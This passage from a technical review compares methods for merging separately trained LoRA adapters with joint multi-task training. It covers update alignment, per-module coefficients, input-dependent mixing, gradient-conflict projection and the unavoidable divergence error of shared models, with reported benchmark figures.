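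Cao and colleagues note that the three points lie almost on a straight line, with more damage at higher overlap, but their further tests don't fit that line. When they added the mathematics module to one trained on the other two subjects together, the cosine was again 0.071, but perplexity rose by 87% instead of the 29% the line predicts.

Some methods align the updates before merging instead of making them perpendicular. KnOTS places the updates for a layer side by side and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength. It then expresses each update in these shared directions and merges the resulting coordinates with a rule such as TIES. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging*, argue that a limited set of shared directions loses information specific to individual tasks. CUR, an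 alternative decomposition, builds its directions from actual columns and rows of the updates.

In a test on eight public LoRA modules for image classification, SVD kept 96% of the squared length of the update for house numbers but only 67% for textures, while CUR kept at least 94% for every task. The updates that lost the most under SVD were also the smallest. The squared length was 2.3 for textures and 37.1 for house numbers, so the strongest shared directions mostly reflect the largest updates.

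Lu and colleagues then combined the two decompositions. On the image tasks, the merged model kept 70.0% of single-task accuracy, compared with 67.7% for KnOTS and 63.7% for TIES alone. On six language tasks with Llama-3 8B, the figures were 93.5%, 92.9% and 87.6%. Alignment clearly helped, but preserving task-specific parts probably doesn't explain the extra gain over KnOTS. If it did, the three image tasks that had lost most under SVD should have benefited most, but their scores changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +1.7 points. The largest gains were for handwritten digits, satellite images and house numbers, for which SVD had kept at least 93%.

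*Let Expert Confidence Guide LoRA Merging* (2026) traces most of the interference among the same eight modules to the strongest direction in each update. This fits the success of methods that even out the strengths, for example by turning directions of strength 5 and 1 into two of strength 3. An average angle between whole updates can therefore miss the directions that cause most of the interference.

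### Giving each module its own weight

A single scale for all modules cannot correct an imbalance between them. Lee, Jeong and Yoon therefore choose a separate coefficient for every module in every layer, using unlabelled examples from each task. Their method relies on the null space of $A$, the set of inputs that $A$ maps to zero. The *null-space ratio* of an input $z$ is the length of its component in the null space divided by the length of $z$. If $A$ keeps only the first coordinate, the input $(3,4)$ has length 5 and its null-space component has length 4, so the ratio is 0.8.

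This ratio fell during training, and examples with lower ratios had higher accuracy. After merging, the method adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent to minimize the average ratio. On the twenty vision tasks, it kept 92.0% of single-module performance, 15 points more than the scaled sum or TIES. On the six language tasks, it kept 92.3%, less than 2 points more than either.

The large average gain on vision comes from only seven tasks. On one of them, labelling every pixel of indoor photographs by object type, the scaled sum kept 1.3% of the module's performance, while the new method kept 85.1%. On eleven others, the scaled sum was already about as good as the individual modules. Combining the same updates in different proportions restored most of the failed modules' performance, so those modules were not incompatible with the rest.

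This adjustment changes only the coefficients and leaves $A$ fixed, so it can lower the ratio only by altering the hidden states that reach $A$ from the layers below. The method's success is therefore indirect evidence that changed inputs to later layers cause part of the loss. The layer-by-layer corrections of Buzzega and colleagues also suggest this.

### Training modules that merge more easily

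Some methods leave the modules separate but change how each is trained. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoTo, which randomly switches each layer's LoRA update on or off at every training step. The probability that an update is on rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training and stays at 1 for the rest. Each layer's update must be useful even when other layers' updates are off, which should make it less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the network.

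Separately trained LoRA modules can interfere when merged even if they were trained for the same task. Zhuang and colleagues trained two modules on the same commonsense reasoning data with different random seeds, then averaged their parameters. With ordinary LoRA, the averaged module reached 39% accuracy, while single modules scored 78% on Llama-2-7B and 81% on Llama-3-8B. With CoTo, the averaged module reached 79%.

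Part of this conflict comes from how the adapters are averaged. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the factors $B$ and $A$ separately, which adds the cross terms described earlier and leaves each trained product $BA$ at a quarter of its strength instead of half. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this by averaging the products.

Zhuang and colleagues tried both ways of averaging when they merged modules for seven language tasks. The table shows average accuracy on those tasks and two others.

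| Model and method of averaging | Ordinary LoRA (%) | CoTo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, factors | 47.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, products | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, factors | 49.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, products | 69.4 | 67.1 |

CoTo helped greatly with averaging the factors but not at all with averaging the products. It seems mainly to make the factors from different runs more compatible, and simply averaging the products gives much of the same benefit. Averaging the products of the two commonsense modules would show how much conflict remains between runs on the same task.

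Random starting values account for much of the difference between runs. In a test on texture images at a moderate learning rate, two ordinary LoRA runs with different starting values ended 1.81 apart in parameter space, while two with almost the same starting values ended 0.07 apart. At a learning rate ten times higher, the distances were 3.12 and 1.71. People who plan to merge their modules could agree on starting values before training, although these distances alone don't prove that accuracy after merging would improve.

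The training objective also affects interference. *Let Expert Confidence Guide LoRA Merging* reports that modules trained to larger margins, meaning that the correct class scores further above the others, resist interference better. With a larger margin, it takes a larger disturbance to change the answer. For such modules, fully equalizing the strengths removes more skill than it protects, so the best merging rule depends on how the modules were trained.

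Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, also changed how the training data was divided. They grouped examples by text similarity and trained one module per group. With Phi-3, merging these 10 modules averaged 68.9% on ten unfamiliar tasks, compared with 67.2% for merging 256 modules trained on one task each. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 64.9% and 61.9%. A further step that separates shared from task-specific parts of the updates added only 0.2 and 0.1 points. The number of modules changed along with the grouping, so a fairer comparison would include 10 modules trained on random groups.

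Signs that adapters will merge poorly may appear before training ends. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, found useful predictors in the first few percent of training, chiefly how the updates and gradients for different tasks align and how much they disturb shared representations.

### Weights that depend on the input

All the merges above produce a single set of model weights that is used for every input. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents LoGo, a method that chooses a new combination for each input from a pool of 260 modules. The model processes the input once with every module attached. LoGo then measures the length of each module's output at one point in the last layer, keeps the 20 modules with the largest outputs, and gives them mixing weights that are proportional to those lengths and add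 up to 1.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this beat equal weights in all five groups of tasks, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. Lee, Das and colleagues also compared the selected modules' outputs and found that only 16% of pairs pointed in opposing directions. They conclude that destructive interference is "not a dominant effect" under their method.

The results mostly support this. Combining 20 modules worked better than using only the top-ranked one for translation, answering factual questions and turning data into text, and about equally well for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, however, the single module scored 43.3% and the combination 38.3%. The share of opposing pairs is also weak evidence, because modules that push in the same direction can overshoot when added at full strength, though LoGo avoids this by averaging.

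Its success doesn't rule out serious interference in fixed merges. A fixed merge applies every module to every input, including inputs from unrelated tasks, and Lee, Das and colleagues show that even a single module can do harm on an unrelated task. Their base model solved 3.8% of GSM8K problems. A mathematics module raised this to 14.6%, while a medical module lowered it to 2.4% and a creative-writing module to 1.4%. Choosing modules for each input keeps most of the unsuitable ones out.

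Choosing modules once per input is not enough when different parts of the output need different modules. *MORE* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where each module is trained to reproduce one subject's appearance. If a request names two subjects, using the same merged weights for the whole image gives every part of it both identities. No way of merging the weights can prevent this. The remedy is to apply each module only to the region where its subject should appear.

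### Why results differ between sets of modules

Finished modules differ in training data, seed, size and quality at once, and these differences can reverse the ranking of merging methods. Two studies, one by Lu and colleagues and one by Lee, Jeong and Yoon, merged modules for the same six language tasks on Llama-3 8B. The table shows each merged model's accuracy as a percentage of single-module accuracy.

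| Method | Lu and colleagues | Lee, Jeong and Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| TIES after KnOTS alignment | 92.9 | 89.4 |
| LoRA-LEGO | 74.5 | 89.6 |

Aligning the updates before merging gained 5.3 points in one study and lost 1.4 in the other. Results for LoRA-LEGO, which groups similar units from different modules before merging them, differed by 15 points between the two studies. Since the base model and tasks were the same, the modules or the details of tuning must explain the reversal. A gain on one set of trained modules is therefore weak evidence about the general cause of interference. Training several sets of modules with different seeds, and testing every merging rule on each set, would show which gains are reliable.

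In *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026), merges of five separately trained modules did worse than one module trained jointly on all five subjects.

Merging can fail even if no module disturbs another. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require one fact from each of two modules. For example, one module might learn who a person's mother is, and the other where the mother was born. Averaging the modules, or choosing between them for each question, often failed to connect such facts, especially when the relevant knowledge was rare in the model's pretraining data. These methods could succeed when the modules' training sets shared a pattern of reasoning or reusable code. A merged model may thus retain both facts but fail to combine them, because neither module learned to use one fact to look up the other.

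## What joint training changes, and where it also fails

Separate and joint training both adjust a module's parameters in small steps, each opposite to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $L(m_1, m_2)$ be the loss on an example from the first module's task with modules $m_1$ and $m_2$ both in the model. Separate training updates $m_1$ with the gradient of $L(m_1, \text{nothing})$. Joint training uses the gradient of $L(m_1, m_2)$, so each step also corrects for the second module's effect on the output.

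In the dilution example, the first prefix should produce an output of 2. When it is trained alone, its attention share of 1/2 and offset of 4 give exactly that output, so the gradient is zero and training stops. Joint training includes the second prefix, which reduces the first prefix's share to 1/5 and its output to 0.8. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the offset is $(0.8 - 2) \times 0.2 = -0.24$, so the next step increases the offset.

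For two weight updates $u$ and $v$, the two gradients differ by approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta_0 + u + v) - \nabla L(\theta_0 + u) \approx H v$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at $\theta_0 + u$. The correction is therefore large when the second update moves the weights in directions of high curvature, where plain addition also does the most harm.

Joint training also gives the second module a gradient from the first module's examples, which separate training never does. Suppose a question about patient A has the correct output 1. A's cartridge contributes a value of 1, B's contributes 0, and each gets half of the attention, so the output is 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of B's key is 0.125, so the next step lowers that score.

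### Three ingredients

Joint training can differ from separate training in three ways. The other module is present when the model computes its loss, the optimiser updates both modules, and the examples may need both, as a negative review of a Mexican restaurant does. The experiments combine these ingredients differently:

| Procedure | Other modules present | Modules updated together | Examples need both |
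|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | No | No | No |
| New skill prompt beside frozen earlier ones | Yes | No | No |
| *Tailor*'s connector | Yes | No, only the connector | Yes, with guessed labels |
| LoRA-Flow | Yes | No, only the mixing weights | Yes |
| Mixed-visibility training of cartridges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qian and colleagues' joint prefixes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with guessed labels |

The cartridge results show that modules can sometimes be trained to work together without examples that need several of them. But training a module with others present isn't always enough, as the skill prompt results show.

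None of these experiments isolates the effect of updating the modules together. Hardalov and colleagues didn't test a version of mixed-visibility training that updates only the right cartridge. That version would still let the right cartridge learn to attract more attention, without training the others to attract less. If accuracy with all 20 cartridges loaded stayed near 77.8%, people could train new cartridges beside old ones without changing the old ones.

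The effect of examples that need both modules is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. *qa-FLoRA* (Shukla, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) combined a LoRA module for Chinese, Russian or Spanish with one for mathematics, code or medicine, and tested the model on tasks that need both, such as a mathematics problem written in Chinese. LoRA-Flow keeps both modules frozen and trains a small network to set their weights, using 200 translated examples for each mathematics or code pair and 280 for each medical pair. LoRAHub searches for good weights using the same examples. The qa-FLoRA method uses no examples and, for each query and layer, gives more weight to the module that changes the model's next-token probabilities more.

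| Way of setting the weights | Uses examples that need both | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | No | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| qa-FLoRA | No | 25.8 | 44.2 |
| LoRAHub | Yes | 26.4 | – |
| LoRA-Flow | Yes | 30.9 | 46.1 |

Without examples that need both modules, qa-FLoRA achieved about half of LoRA-Flow's gain on Llama-2 and three quarters of it on Llama-3. Much of the gain therefore comes from combining the modules in better proportions, which sometimes doesn't require such examples. Training on them can also produce worse results than weighting the modules equally. On code problems described in Chinese, Llama-3 scored 36.6% with LoRA-Flow and 48.2% with equal weights, although that test has only 164 problems.

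These figures don't measure the gap to joint training, because the language and subject modules never trained together.

### Merged modules against one shared module

*Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* comes closer to a direct comparison. It reports results on Qwen-2.5-7B for five separate modules merged in three ways, and for one module trained on all five subjects (general knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning and medicine).

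| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Five separate modules, averaged | 64.9 |
| Five separate modules, merged with DARE | 65.6 |
| Five separate modules, merged with TIES | 65.9 |
| One shared module, equal mix, half the data | 65.5 |
| One shared module, all the data | 66.2 |
| One shared module, half the data, with CoDA | 68.0 |

Merging and plain joint training were roughly tied, with the best merge scoring between the two ordinary shared modules and within half a point of each. Only CoDA, the method that *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* proposes, was clearly ahead. Every 100 steps, CoDA runs the shared module on 256 unlabelled examples per subject and measures how confident the model is and how its hidden states have moved. It then gives more data and a larger loss weight to subjects that are still improving and whose hidden states are moving in similar directions. Code's share of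 the training, for example, fell from about 20% at the start to below 10% once its score stopped rising.

The comparison omits the rank of the separate modules and how much data each was trained on. If each had rank 8, like the shared module, the merge had five times as many trained parameters. That difference could matter because *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) reports that a single LoRA module trained on pooled tasks keeps improving as its rank rises. With a similar number of parameters, the single module did about as well as more complicated designs with several LoRA components. A fair comparison also needs modules applied to the same parts of the model, as in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, where every specialist adapts the same weight matrices.

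*Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (Tian, Ledent and Sun, 2026) compared methods using the same rank and number of modules for each. LoRAHub, which in its original form learns weights for modules that are already trained, averaged 61.5% over four benchmarks. HydraLoRA, which jointly trains one shared matrix $A$, several matrices $B$ and a router that weights the $B$ matrices for each input, averaged 61.7%. So separate modules with sensible weights can again be about as good as jointly trained ones.

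Separately trained LoRA modules can fail completely when averaged with equal weights. Their accuracy was 88.2% on 5 aerial-image tasks but 2.0% on 15. Tian and colleagues present this as a failure of multi-task LoRA at scale, but the figures come from averaging, which also cuts each of the 15 updates to a fifteenth of its strength. Their jointly trained method scored 91.7% on the 15 tasks, still below the 94.5% that single-task LoRA reached.

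Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, combined small complete models instead of add-on modules. They trained one model on Wikipedia, one on program code and one on educational web pages, then combined the models' output probabilities with a trained gate. The combined system had about 20 million parameters and an average loss per token of 4.99, compared with 5.13 for a single model of the same total size trained on all three sources. The standard deviations over five seeds were about 0.01. The separate models shared no layers, so they could not interfere with each other's hidden states. However, the gate needs the whole text before it can set the weights, which isn't possible while a model is still generating the text.

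### One cartridge for a whole collection

The parameters of a shared module have to serve every task. Hardalov and colleagues trained a single cartridge on each of three document collections and compared it with one cartridge per document:

| Collection | Shared, 20,000 positions (%) | Shared, 28,672 positions (%) | One per document, right one given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (LongHealth) | 70.5 | 72.6 | 80.1 |
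| Stories and articles (QuALITY) | 64.2 | 65.2 | 77.6 |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 14.1 | 13.0 | 45.0 |

The compression in the last column is 10-fold for patient records and 20-fold for the other two. The separate cartridges have an advantage in that column because the model received only the cartridge for the right document. In a fairer comparison on the patient records, with all 20 jointly trained cartridges loaded, accuracy was 77.8%. This was still 5 points above the best shared cartridge, although the 20 cartridges had only about 11,700 positions in total.

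For the financial reports at 2-fold compression, accuracy was 62.7% with the right cartridge and 52.8% when a search system chose five cartridges for each question. If choosing cartridges also lowered accuracy by about 10 points at 20-fold compression, separate cartridges would still have an advantage of about 20 points.

Hardalov and colleagues blame the poor result on destructive interference between gradient updates from different documents. Limited space is an unlikely cause, because the 380 separate cartridges also have about 20,000 positions in total, and enlarging the shared cartridge didn't help. But the model may also have had trouble finding the right figures among 20,000 positions when it answered. Measuring the gradients during training would help separate these explanations.

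### Conflicting gradients

Suppose two tasks share a module with two parameters, and their gradients are $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −3. When the dot product is negative, a small gradient descent step on one task raises the other task's loss, which researchers call a gradient conflict. Joint training uses the sum of the gradients, $(2, 1)$. With a step size of 0.1, the first task's loss falls by about 0.6, but the second's rises by about 0.1.

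*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) proposes Ortho-LoRA, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

This gives $g_1' = (1.5, 1.5)$, and the same operation on the second gradient gives $g_2' = (0, 1)$. The same step size now lowers the first loss by about 0.45 and the second by about 0.1. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections, so Ortho-LoRA shuffles the tasks at every step.

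Ortho-LoRA applies the test separately to the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. If the dot product is 2 for $A$ and −1 for $B$, the total is 1, and a test on all the parameters together would miss the conflict in $B$. Multiplying $A$ by a constant and dividing $B$ by it can also change the sign of the total, even though the product $BA$ and the signs for the separate matrices stay the same.

Projection can't help if the tasks need exactly opposite changes. If $g_2 = -g_1$, it reduces both gradients to zero, and training stops.

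The results in *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* suggest that reducing conflict helps moderately. With an equal mix of subjects, 41% of gradient pairs conflicted. PCGrad, the earlier projection method on which Ortho-LoRA builds, raised the average score from 65.5% to 66.6%. CoDA reduced conflicts to 24% and scored 68.0%, but only 0.7 points of its 2.5-point gain came from the part that accounts for how subjects affect each other. The other 1.8 points came from favouring subjects in which the model still had room to improve.

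Tian and colleagues argue that LoRA updates inside attention sublayers make conflicts worse. A finance task may need the word "bank" to attend to words about money, while a geography task needs it to attend to words about rivers. The two groups of words compete for weight in the softmax. The researchers therefore placed the updates beside whole sublayers, like parallel adapters. Average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.1% with the same number of trained parameters.

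Their evidence that fewer conflicts caused this gain is weak. They compared gradients from pairs of examples and found an average cosine similarity of −0.054 for updates inside attention and −0.013 for updates beside the sublayers, which they describe as a 76% reduction in conflict. But the values varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.201 and 0.169. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the share of conflicting pairs fell only from about 61% to 53%.

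In a second measurement, on different data, the average cosine between gradients fell from 0.579 to 0.540. Tian and colleagues interpret the decrease as less conflict, but a lower positive cosine means that the gradients agree less. LoRA may simply work better in the new location. Placing updates only beside the feed-forward sublayers reached 63.0% with half as many parameters, and He and colleagues found parallel adapters effective there even for single tasks. Training both versions on one task at a time would show how much of the gain is unrelated to conflict.

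Penalizing overlap between modules also has limits. In Tian and colleagues' experiments on reasoning tasks, a moderate penalty raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but a penalty four times as strong eliminated that gain.

Joint training can also fail when the tasks are compatible. In *LoRA-Diffusion*, adapters trained on three pooled tasks averaged 49.2% over five seeds. One run collapsed, and the other four reached only about 60% to 63%. Ordinary LoRA scored 96.0% on the same pooled tasks, so the tasks can be learned together.

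### Error that a shared model cannot avoid

When tasks require different outputs and the model has no way to tell which task it is doing, better training can't remove the error. Cortes and colleagues use an exact formula for this. Let $p_k$ be the distribution of texts for task $k$, let $\lambda_k$ be the task's weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and let $p_\lambda = \sum_k \lambda_k p_k$ be the pooled distribution. For any model $\pi$,

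$$\sum_k \lambda_k D_{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \pi) = D_{KL}(p_\lambda \,\|\, \pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k D_{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_\lambda)$$

The left side is the model's average error on the individual tasks. The first term on the right measures how badly the model fits the pooled data and is zero for a perfect fit. The last term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the tasks differ and doesn't depend on the model. It is zero if all tasks have the same distribution, and it can't exceed the entropy of the task weights, which is 0.69 for two equally weighted tasks.

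Suppose positive reviews always continue "The food was" with "great" and negative ones always continue it with "awful". A shared module trained equally on both, with no label in the input, does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5. Its cross-entropy loss on each task is then 0.69, however large the module is. Two separate modules can each give the right word a probability of 1, because the user selects the module for the task. A label in the prompt would also let a shared module distinguish the tasks.

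The formula applies to the gated combination of Cortes and colleagues as well as to single models, because the combination is also a single probability distribution over texts. Their conclusion that it avoids the divergence penalty is therefore too strong. Their guarantee for the gate limits the error on the pooled data, which is the first term on the right, and a perfect single model would also reduce that term to zero.

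The penalty can also be small. Cortes and colleagues tested sequences of numbers that either count up or count down from a random start. The second number reveals the direction, so an ideal single model is uncertain about the direction only when predicting that number. Their trained single models still did worse than the gate when each direction made up between 30% and 70% of the test data. The divergence alone can't explain that difference, since the gate is subject to it too. The single models may have been harder to train, or the gate may have benefited from reading the whole sequence first.

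Joint training removes the mismatch between training modules separately and using them together, but it can't satisfy two tasks that require different outputs from the same input.

### Combinations and numbers outside training

Joint training corrects only for interference between modules that are active in the same training step. Cartridges trained with up to 10 active at once still lost 22.5 points when all 20 were loaded. In Gu and colleagues' test, jointly trained prefixes were similarly weak on positive business news, a combination that was rare in the data.

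Accuracy can fall even when the number of loaded cartridges is within the range used in training. For the financial reports, Hardalov and colleagues trained with at most 10 active cartridges. At 2-fold compression, loading 10 retrieved cartridges instead of 5 lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 50.7%, even though retrieving more cartridges makes it more likely that the right document is included. They suggest that training with more active cartridges might help.

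Joint training probably extends better to new combinations when the modules have similar roles. Twenty cartridges have more than a million possible subsets, so training covers only a small fraction of them. But irrelevant patient records all have the same role, so a cartridge trained not to disturb the answer when combined with some of them may also leave it undisturbed when combined with others. For sentiment and cuisine modules, the right adjustment may differ for each pair. LoRA-Flow, for example, needed a new set of examples for each of the nine pairs of language and subject.

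Adding a module later poses a harder problem, because the existing modules were trained without it. Removing one can also cause problems, since modules trained only as a pair may not work alone, as in the two-loss example. Mixed-visibility training reduces that risk by also training each cartridge alone.
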